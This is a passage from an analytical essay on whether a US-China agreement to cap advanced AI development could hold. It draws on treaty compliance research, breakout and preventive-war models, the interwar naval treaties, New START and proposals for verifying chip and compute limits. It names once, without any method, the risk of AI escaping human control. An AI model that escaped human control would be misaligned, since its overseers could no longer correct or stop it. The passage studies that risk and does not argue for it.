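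A simplified example shows why. Suppose 100 countries share an atmosphere. A country that cuts its pollution pays 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1, so no country would do this alone. Four countries acting together each pay 3.5 and receive 4, so they gain. If one of the four left, the other three would receive only 3 each and would stop cutting, so each member has a reason to stay. Membership settles at four because a fifth member could leave, save 3.5 and lose only 1, while the other four kept cutting.

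Now suppose that the cost of cutting is 95.5. By the same reasoning, 96 countries have to act together to gain from it, and each of them is needed.

| Cost of cutting | Countries that join | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 |
| 95.5 | 96 | 432 | 450 |

The treaty attracts nearly everyone only when full cooperation would achieve little. Where cooperation could achieve a great deal, almost everyone stays out.

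The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, attracted both rich and poor countries and required real cuts. Barrett's 2008 article attributes much of this to the way the treaty changed the payoffs. The treaty barred members from trading in the chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose part of its market. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise production would have moved to countries the treaty did not cover, but they never had to impose it.

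The protocol also paid poorer countries to join. Under a 1990 amendment, rich countries covered developing countries' costs of complying through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries had more time to make their cuts but had to reach the same end point.

It is uncertain how much of the success was due to these devices. Downs and colleagues cite studies, including earlier work by Barrett, suggesting that countries cut little more than they would have anyway, and they note that most of the reductions came before the treaty was ratified. In a later article, Barrett grants that conditions were unusually favourable, since substitutes were cheap compared with the harm from skin cancer and the firms that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones.

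An agreement on AI would start with an advantage, because two countries hold most of the means of building advanced models, and neither could leave and expect the other to keep complying. Other countries would have more reason to free-ride. Members could deter this by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. They would want to maintain the ban, because an outsider could use the chips to build what they had given up. Access to monitored data centres could take the place of Montreal's payments. The ban would be less of a deterrent to any country that learned to make its own chips.

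### Whether states break treaties on purpose

The argument so far assumes that states cheat when they expect to gain from it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that this explains most breaches. They argue that states more often fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skill to carry it out, or because social and economic conditions change. If so, the remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing.

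They also give reasons to expect states to comply by default. Recalculating costs and benefits takes up officials' time, so a government that has adopted a rule tends to go on following it. Bureaucracies work by following rules, and an official who proposes breaking one has to justify the proposal. States also spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. Chayes and Chayes present default compliance as a useful assumption and say that nobody can prove it, or its opposite, by counting cases. They ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

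Downs and colleagues argue that states comply well with treaties that are shallow, meaning they require little change, and several of their examples come from arms control. SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement of 1979, let each side's number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Deeper treaties have usually come with stronger enforcement. The trade round that cut tariffs and other barriers most sharply also created the WTO, whose members can no longer block rulings against themselves.

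They also look at breaches, because states that calculate their interests should cheat most often on treaties that demand a lot. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, was in their account the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and it had the worst compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, as did an Italian cruiser. Loose wording explains some of the disputes, such as the one over what counted as a fortification, but not the false tonnages. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about.

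The naval treaty is a closer parallel to a ceiling on AI training than most environmental rules are, because both require rivals to give up military advantage. This supports the argument of Downs and colleagues, but their evidence on deep treaties is thin because states have made few of them. The 1991 START treaty cut warheads by about 40 per cent, but it came as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and nobody knows what either side would have built without it.

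Chayes and Chayes suggest judging a treaty by whether the level of compliance is acceptable, given what the treaty protects. A fishing agreement can survive some illegal fishing. Under an AI agreement, a few late reports would matter little, but a single successful breakout could defeat the agreement's purpose. Their point about ambiguity would still apply. The MIRI draft treats training a model from scratch differently from further training an old one. Such a rule will produce honest disputes about which of the two a developer was doing, and a suspicious rival may take an honest mistake for a breakout.

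### Binding one's own firms and agencies

A government may want to comply with an agreement that its own subjects would break. Wolford and Rider, in *Weak sovereignty and interstate war*, model a government that has to spend money to make its subjects keep an agreement with a foreign state. If the cost is too high, the foreign state can tolerate the violations, offer terms generous enough to pay for enforcement, or go to war to solve the problem itself. In 1916 the Mexican government could not stop Pancho Villa's rebels from raiding New Mexico, and American troops entered Mexico to pursue them. When Soviet forces had to leave East Germany, it was unclear whether the soldiers would obey, so West Germany promised 12 billion marks to house them in the Soviet Union.

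AI companies would be subjects of this kind. A firm that exceeds a training limit keeps the extra profit, while its country bears the consequences if the agreement collapses. The firm may therefore want to cheat when its government does not. To make cheating unprofitable, the government must ensure that the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching the firm exceeds the firm's gain. Where a fine would not deter a firm because it expects cheating to let it dominate the market, the government needs to use licences and monitors inside the data centres.

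The foreign government's position is even harder, since it cannot easily tell a company's unauthorised training run from a state project that the state denies. Military and intelligence agencies add to the difficulty, because a leader may not know everything they are doing. Evaluators inside American labs would therefore restrain the companies as well as reassure Beijing.

### How fear of catastrophe changes the payoffs

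Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the likely winner of an AI race would do better not to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field.) They reject the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does. In their view, racing adds several separate risks of catastrophe, including AI that escapes human control and wars that states start to stop a rival from winning.

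A simple model shows how a state's incentive to break out of an agreement depends on the size of that risk. Let the total gains from advanced AI be worth 1, and let s be the share a state would hold under the agreement. If the state secretly broke out and succeeded, it would hold all the gains, unless the breakout caused a catastrophe that left nothing for anyone. Let p be the chance of catastrophe that the state thinks its breakout would add. Complying is then worth s and breaking out is worth 1 − p, so the state gains by breaking out only if p is below 1 − s.

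With an equal split, a state is tempted only if it puts the added risk below 50 per cent, and a state that would hold 90 per cent of the gains is tempted only if it puts the risk below 10 per cent. Belief in a large risk can thus remove the greed from the prisoner's dilemma without any threat of punishment. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (2021) reaches a related result, that unarmed peace can hold in a one-off dispute over insecure output, depending partly on how destructive war would be.

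A state may still race because it fears that the other side will. A state that puts the added risk at 60 per cent under an equal split has no wish to break out alone, but it gets nothing if the other side breaks out. If both race, and we assume the same 60 per cent risk and an even chance of winning, the race is worth 0.2 to it. Complying is then the better choice only if the state thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to comply too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

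The two governments may also disagree about the added risk. Suppose one puts it at 60 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. Under an equal split, the second is strongly tempted to break the agreement, and the first has good reason to be afraid if it knows this. No other split would remove the temptation for both, because the first needs a share of at least 40 per cent and the second at least 90 per cent. In general, such a split exists only if their two estimates add up to 100 per cent or more. With estimates of 80 and 30 per cent, for example, shares of 25 and 75 per cent would work.

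The government that worries less then gets the larger share. Each government therefore has a reason to understate its fears during the negotiations, which makes it hard to tell a sceptic from a hard bargainer. According to Rendall and colleagues, Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which rules out a race that everybody loses. This might be his belief or a bargaining position, and an adversary would have to plan for both.

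Evidence that moved both governments towards a high estimate would therefore do more than any clause in a treaty, but it would not remove the temptation of small breakouts. Suppose both sides agree that AI is dangerous and set a ceiling at the point where slightly more capability would add 2 to the two countries' combined benefit and 2 to their combined harm. A state that goes slightly over the ceiling alone keeps the whole benefit and bears half the harm, so it gains 1. Greater fear leads the two governments to set a lower ceiling, but each would still like to exceed it by a little.

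Some of the other things the model leaves out favour compliance. A breakout may fail. If a state puts the added risk at only 10 per cent and expects a failed attempt to leave it with 0.2, then under an equal split it still complies as long as it gives a secret project less than about a 43 per cent chance of success. A successful breakout may also bring less than everything. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from attacks planned by a superintelligence, and the view of others that espionage would soon erode any lead. A government might also count human extinction as far worse than gaining nothing. If it counts extinction as a loss equal to the total gains, the risk below which it is tempted to cheat falls from 50 per cent to 25.

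The model also leaves out factors that work against an agreement. A leader who expects to lose office or be overthrown might accept a risk that the country's people would refuse. A government might think its own engineers are more careful than the rival's, and so see its own breakout as less risky than the other side's. The model treats the share s as fixed when the parties sign, though one of them may later grow strong enough to demand more.

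## Shifts in power and promises that cannot be believed

The breakout model above fixed each state's share of the gains at signing. In practice one side usually grows faster and can then insist on better terms. If both sides expect this, they may fail to agree on anything today, even though many deals would leave both better off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the faster-growing side cannot make a believable promise to keep a deal that it will later gain by breaking.

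### Why a declining state may fight now

Fearon's 1995 article starts from the cost of war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting would cost each 10. War is then worth 40 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Different odds would change which divisions both prefer, but some would exist as long as fighting costs something and the territory can be divided.

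A division also has to last. Suppose one of the states is growing stronger. It would like to promise to keep to today's terms, because a war now, while it is still weak, would probably go badly. But once it is strong, it will be able to get more by threatening war, and nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining state expects to give in to the new demand when it comes, since fighting from weakness would be worse. In the meantime, the rising state can offer only a larger share of this year's benefits, at most all of them. If that would not make up for the coming loss, the declining state does better to fight at once.

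This is a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it gains by striking first. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common, and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The two states judge each other correctly, agree about who is stronger, and would both like to avoid the losses of war. The declining state may still fight, even if it expects no attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain from a strong position later.

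The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept harsher terms, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now.

### How large the shift has to be

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, secessionist wars and political parties that constrain their successors. In each, a temporarily weak party has to buy off a strong one over several periods, but the weak party will become strong enough to stop paying before all the payments are made. Powell's general condition is that bargaining must fail when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

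Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's (δ = 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 10. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole stream and each side loses 0.5 by fighting. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning now, and p′ its chance from next year on.

Fighting now is worth 10p − 0.5 to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole benefit, 1. From next year the rising state can secure 10(1 − p′) − 0.5 by fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 10p′ + 0.5. It therefore fights now if

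10p − 0.5 > 1 + 0.9(10p′ + 0.5).

With p = 0.70, fighting is worth 6.5, and the state fights if p′ falls below about 0.56. A fall of about 14 percentage points in one year therefore makes peace impossible, whoever makes the offers.

A smaller fall in power can also lead to war if the declining state bargains badly. The calculation above assumes that this state gets everything that peace saves after the shift. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the offers and keeps that saving, so the declining state gets 10p′ − 0.5. With the same numbers, war then follows if p′ falls below about 0.66. If p′ falls to between 0.56 and 0.66, peace depends on how the two states would share the saving later.

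Valuing the future more made agreements easier to keep in the repeated arms-limit game, but here it makes them harder to keep, because a patient state cares more about the years when it will be weak. The table keeps the starting chance at 0.70 and each side's cost of war at 5 per cent of the stream.

| Weight on next year (δ) | One-year fall that makes war certain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | No fall is large enough |
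| 0.5 | 45 points |
| 0.7 | 25 points |
| 0.9 | 14 points |
| 0.99 | 10 points |

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this with paid participants, who divided a resource over repeated rounds while their bargaining strength changed. Tingley set the chance of another round at either 0.7 or 0.3. The model behind the experiment predicts more waste when another round is more likely, and the results supported this prediction. This is evidence that people respond to the incentive when it is given to them in numbers. Governments, however, have to estimate the odds themselves, and they face far larger losses.

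Slow shifts in power can also cause war if they last. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 8 points a year for three years, from 0.70 to 0.46. No single year's fall comes near the 14-point threshold. But even if the state received the whole benefit in each of those years, that would be worth only 2.71, and what it could expect afterwards is worth at most 3.72 today. The total, 6.43, is less than the 6.5 it would get from fighting now. Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary. If the chance fell by 5 points a year instead, the same calculation would no longer rule out peace.

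Powell himself doubts that economic growth shifts military power fast enough to cause wars in this way, although he says it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. The three-year example weakens this doubt a little, but it still requires a decline much faster than the pace at which one economy normally overtakes another.

### Striking first, and trading away strength

Powell's later article *War as a Commitment Problem* showed that two other causes of war work in the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. The other is bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights or the fortified borderlands that Czechoslovakia lost in 1938. A state that gives up a ridge protecting the rest of its territory is weaker in every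 later negotiation, whereas giving up a little land elsewhere may be harmless.

When states are patient and war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, bargaining breaks down once the shift, the first-strike advantage or the jump in strength exceeds d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a tenth, for example, the limit is about 11 percentage points. The more destructive a war would be, the higher the limit.

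Fearon compares the first-strike problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and repeated encounters do not help, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. The repeated arms-limit game is therefore less reassuring, since it assumed that the victim of a breach could still punish it. Fearon doubts, though, that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that war was bound to come whatever they agreed.

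### Bargaining over power itself

If a rising state's future strength is the problem, it could give up some of that strength. Fearon mentions this possibility, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) develops it in a model where states divide both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. In that model war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

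In the worked example, the declining state would fight if its chance of winning were about to fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and the rising state would get 2.5 from that war. Suppose the rising state instead cancels enough of its arms programme that the declining state's chance falls only to 0.67, and hands over all of this year's benefit. The declining state can then count on at least 6.58 and has no reason to fight. The rising state keeps 3.42, so it does better by disarming than by being attacked while weak.

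States have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held the rebuilt French navy at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux's examples also include the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority so that neither country could quietly rearm. He suspects that many more cases leave no trace, because states that expect arming to cause trouble may not arm.

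Bargains over power can fail because some kinds of strength cannot be given up in small amounts. A state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon, so its concession may be too small to satisfy its rival, or so large that the state itself then has reason to be afraid. Other kinds of strength are hard to separate from prosperity. China, in Chadefaux's example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Bargaining can also fail when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, and so sees little point in giving up benefits now in exchange for years of peace.

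Secrecy causes a different kind of failure. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If the other state can see the programme, the threat of preventive war deters it. War becomes possible when the programme might be hidden. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a chance q that its rival is secretly arming, which would cut the declining state's chance of winning a war from 0.70 to 0.40. Suppose also that the rival gives way completely this year and that the two later share equally what peace saves. Waiting is then worth 7.3 to the declining state if the rival is innocent and 4.6 if it is arming. Fighting is worth 6.5, so the declining state attacks once q exceeds about 30 per cent, even if the rival is still probably innocent. Debs and Monteiro's main illustration is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003,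 over weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

### What the record shows

The theory is hard to test because it depends on what leaders expected, which nobody recorded as a number. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) instead estimates each state's future power with a statistical model and tests whether the estimates predict who starts wars. It finds that the higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely the other state in the pair is to attack it, as the theory predicts. But estimates made afterwards from data may differ from what leaders believed at the time, and if states avoid dangerous shifts, as Chadefaux suggests, the shifts that do occur are not a representative sample.

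Long wars offer indirect support for the idea that commitment problems help explain war. Hidden information can explain why fighting starts, but after several years both sides know fairly well how strong the other is. Powell cites Fearon's count that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. A commitment problem could keep such wars going, although so could other factors, such as profits from looting.

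Many shifts in power pass peacefully. In 1999 NATO, the American-led alliance, admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Russia had opposed the enlargement and had most of a decade to stop it, but did not use force. One obvious reason is the harm Russia would have suffered in a war with NATO.

Two objections are more serious. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that weak but rising states also start wars, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising state will want peace until it has finished rising. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem. In the models, one side takes everything and the war ends the rivalry permanently, but most real wars leave both states in existence, and the loser may start growing again.

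### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a stronger economy and had announced plans for a fleet "second to none". Japan was also building warships fast. The British government could expect to fall behind, and by 1919 one American adviser was comparing Britain's relations with the United States to its relations with Germany before 1914.

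The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with the shift by limiting the ships themselves. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy fixed their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, with similar limits for aircraft carriers. According to Chadefaux, the parties destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The treaty comes close to Chadefaux's model because the United States, which had the greatest capacity to expand its fleet, gave up part of that expansion. However, Congress had been reluctant to pay for the American programme, so some of the ships given up might never have been completed.

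Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. Its naval staff believed that 70 per cent would be enough to defeat an American force that had crossed the Pacific, and that 60 per cent would not. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in its own waters.

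The limits soon shifted competition to ships the ratio did not cover, mainly cruisers, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to those. Japan got close to 70 per cent overall and parity in submarines, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Japan's naval staff objected fiercely. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died the following year. Officers who opposed any ratio gained control of naval policy.

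On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. At a new conference in London it asked for a common upper limit for all the main navies, and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The treaty's limits lapsed at the end of that year.

The ratio held back the United States more than Japan, because American shipyards could have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. Many Japanese officers nevertheless saw it only as a mark of inferiority and an obstacle to expansion in China, and the settlement failed when Japan left. One explanation is that Japanese leaders had changed their minds about what they wanted, which a limit on ships could not prevent.

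The events of 1940 and 1941 bear on the objection from Monteiro and Debs. In 1940 the United States ordered a vast expansion of its navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Whether Japan counts as rising or declining depends on the period, because it had risen for decades but by 1941 its leaders foresaw a steep decline, made worse by an American oil embargo. In that respect the attack on Pearl Harbor fits the theory quite well.

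### Would a lead in AI provoke a war?

A fleet takes years to build, and a foreign power can count the ships as they leave the yard. A lead in AI could open much faster, because a developer that has trained a model can run copies on every suitable chip it controls. If AI development is automated, a lead of a few months might widen before the follower could close it. Powell doubted that economic growth alone shifts power fast enough to break a settlement, but a lead that widened this way would be the kind of rapid shift he had in mind.

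*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to advanced AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. In Fearon's terms, such a war would be mainly preventive. The essay gives more weight to the commitment problem than to hidden information. The leading state may sincerely intend to treat its rival well, but it cannot prove that it will still do so once nobody can resist it.

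The strongest reason to doubt that this fear would lead to war between the United States and China is that both have nuclear weapons. In the worked example, if a war would do the declining state damage worth 6 out of 10 or more, no shift in power, however large, makes it fight, provided that the rising state gives way completely for the first year. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. But this result depends on valuing the worst possible peace at zero. A government that expected subjugation or extinction under its rival's superintelligence would value that peace at less than zero, and might accept terrible risks to avoid it. It would also have less destructive options than war, such as sabotaging data centres.

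Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection applies strongly here. An attack on data centres would leave the researchers alive and their methods known, so the leader could rebuild, perhaps underground. The attack would delay the leader and make it an enemy. A state that was only a year or two behind and needed the time might still find this attractive, but the attack would not settle who ends up ahead.

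A government also has to believe a shift in power is coming before it will fear it. China's effort to make its own chips will take many years, which makes sense mainly if its leaders expect to have that much time. If they also share Fearon's view that nuclear deterrents could survive a superintelligence, they would dislike an American lead but not see it as a reason for war.

Debs and Monteiro's argument implies a danger even if both governments are cautious, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what is running inside it. A government that suspected a secret leap would have to act without proof, and a rival that had made no leap would find it hard to prove that. Choiseul could reassure Britain by keeping a smaller fleet, since anyone could count the ships. An American president who held back a powerful model could not reassure China in the same way unless Chinese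 inspectors could see inside American laboratories.

### What an equal ceiling would do to the leader

A treaty that holds both countries to the same level of AI would, like the naval ratios, remove the fear that one of them will suddenly pull far ahead. This is the strongest argument for Plan A's shared ceiling.

The same ceiling would erase the United States' lead, and critics can fairly say that Plan A would strengthen China. Once China had caught up, it could leave the agreement, or threaten to leave unless it got better terms, and it cannot make a believable promise today not to do this. The United States, which China now has reason to fear, would therefore come to have reason to fear China. Chadefaux describes this as the danger of making too large a concession.

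How much of its lead the leader could sensibly give up depends on how bad the race is. A race is like the wars in these models because the winner may take most of the benefits and the contest may destroy much of what both sides want. If both governments are patient, Powell's limit of d/(1 − d) can be applied to how far the agreement would lower the leader's chance of coming out ahead in a resumed race. Here d is the share of everything at stake that the race is expected to destroy.

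| Expected loss from racing | Largest fall the leader could accept |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 points |
| 30 per cent | 43 points |
| 50 per cent or more | Any fall |

Here, as in the breakout model, the result depends heavily on fear of catastrophe. By this reckoning, an American government that puts the expected loss at a tenth should refuse a deal that requires it to give up a 20-point advantage, while one that puts the loss at a third should accept it.

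The calculation also depends on whether the American lead would last without an agreement. If American chip controls could keep China behind indefinitely, the United States would only lose power by accepting an equal ceiling. If China will have its own advanced chips within a decade, the lead is already shrinking, and the United States could get more in return for giving it up now than later. Britain was in roughly that position in 1922, when it accepted equality with the American navy, which was likely to outgrow its own. The American case is harder to judge, because the country may be gaining ability in AI while losing its hold on the supply of chips.

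The United States could protect its lead by giving it up in stages. It might allow China a higher ceiling only after inspections had worked for a period, or keep its chip controls in place until Chinese chips were being tracked. Each concession would then be small enough for the United States to withstand if the next step failed. China would worry that the United States would stop halfway and keep both the inspections and the lead, so some of the American concessions would have to come early.

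## Inspection and the time left to answer a breach

If the United States gave up its lead in stages, it would have to know at each stage whether China was keeping its side of the bargain. Verification is any means of finding this out, including satellites, spies, exchanged records and inspectors on the ground. An inspector who finds a hidden data centre can only report it, and a government must then decide how to respond. Verification helps because it shortens the time that cheating goes undetected, and in the repeated arms-limit game that time determined whether cheating was worthwhile.

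The other state also needs time to act. Its response window runs from the start of a breakout to the last moment when a response could still undo the advantage. Suppose a secret AI project needs twelve months to gain a decisive lead. Inspectors find it after five months, the other state's government spends two months arguing over the evidence, and its laboratories take three months to resume work. The response then comes after ten months, two months before the project would succeed. If the project needed only eight months, inspectors would still find it three months before it succeeded, but the response would come two months too late.

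### Why arms control is rare

Arming costs money, so two rivals should nearly always prefer a deal that keeps the military balance between them and leaves both richer. Yet such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its innocence by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They think states refuse such inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the host is cheating. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also show how best to attack the base.

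In their model, a deal requires inspection thorough enough to deter the inspected state from cheating. Inspection must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to arm against the other state's weaknesses.

Suppose that B will comply only if A has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a breach, and that satellites alone give A a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that A would win a war half the time, and would attack rather than keep the deal if its chance of winning rose above 60 per cent. If every 10 points of extra detection raised A's chance of winning by 5 points, B could safely allow detection only up to 50 per cent, which is too low to make B comply, so no deal would work. If every 10 points raised it by only 2, any level of detection between 60 and 80 per cent would work.

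Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting a breach would be. Near-perfect inspection would reveal the breach at once, and the other side would be no worse off than if it had never signed. That result fits an AI pause less well, because a state that has paused its laboratories may need months to restart them and could end up worse off for having signed.

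Their first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security agency that guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was then helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors free to watch every possible site could have proved it, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. On either view, a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, because an innocent government may have good reason to refuse.

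The second case explains why the great powers limited warships between the world wars but never armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through the years it took to build. Japan still built cruisers heavier than it announced, but the British Admiralty expected to notice any large excess. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military work, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have shown the French how little Britain had to defend them with.

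During the Cold War, a limit on missiles in fixed silos became possible once satellites could count the silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty that banned these missiles instead had inspectors watch a single factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but nothing about the design of the others.

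Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure covers all spending in the races where the trade-off arose, not just the spending the trade-off caused. The 1987 treaty also followed a change of Soviet leader, and according to the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), treats such political upheaval as something that can itself make arms control possible.

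### New START

New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, shows how inspectors can check a limit without learning much else. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each side told the other how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors could then arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles that held the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them.

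Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites follow it. Both countries used all 18 of their inspections in 2011 and exchanged over 2,300 notifications in the treaty's early years, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

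Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, six months into its full-scale war on Ukraine, and allowed none afterwards. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, complaining that NATO wanted to inspect bases it had helped Ukraine to attack. If the complaint was sincere, it fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since the war had raised the value of anything an inspector might notice. The United States responded in June 2023, when the State Department (2023) announced that it would stop sending Russia data from missile flight tests.

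The American government could still monitor Russia's nuclear forces to some extent without inspections. The State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the government had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. Satellites can monitor silos and submarines, though they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries.

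New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted one that also dealt with China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. This tacit settlement has no inspectors, and either side can end it without notice. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, warned that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

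Little has replaced it. In late September the Kremlin was still saying that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contains no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*) and sets no timetable (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the US and Russia must first make deep cuts, which might be a small opening.

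The treaty lasted more than three years after its inspections stopped, probably because a breach large enough to matter would have been slow and visible from space. Even if one state had secretly added warheads for a year, the other could still have retaliated with its submarines. A breach of an AI agreement may be faster or harder to see, and the other side may have no comparable way to retaliate.

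### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

Several papers propose ways to verify limits on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists up to a hundred possible measures, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these two and six other proposals, and divides verification into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips.

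Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to manage the first task. Cameras and meters on power and network traffic can show what kind of work a data centre is doing. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. If doubt remains, they can cut the power. Nearly all the proposals rely on inspectors' visits.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the second task is also feasible today, because so few firms make the parts. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Their argument applies mainly to the current supply chain. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and China would have to open its chip factories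 for tracking to work there.

Hidden chips are the hard part of inspection, and two of the eight proposals include no way to look for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, while Plan A assumes each side would hide 1.5 per cent. Governments with access to sales records should be able to trace more chips than outsiders can, so the two figures may not conflict.

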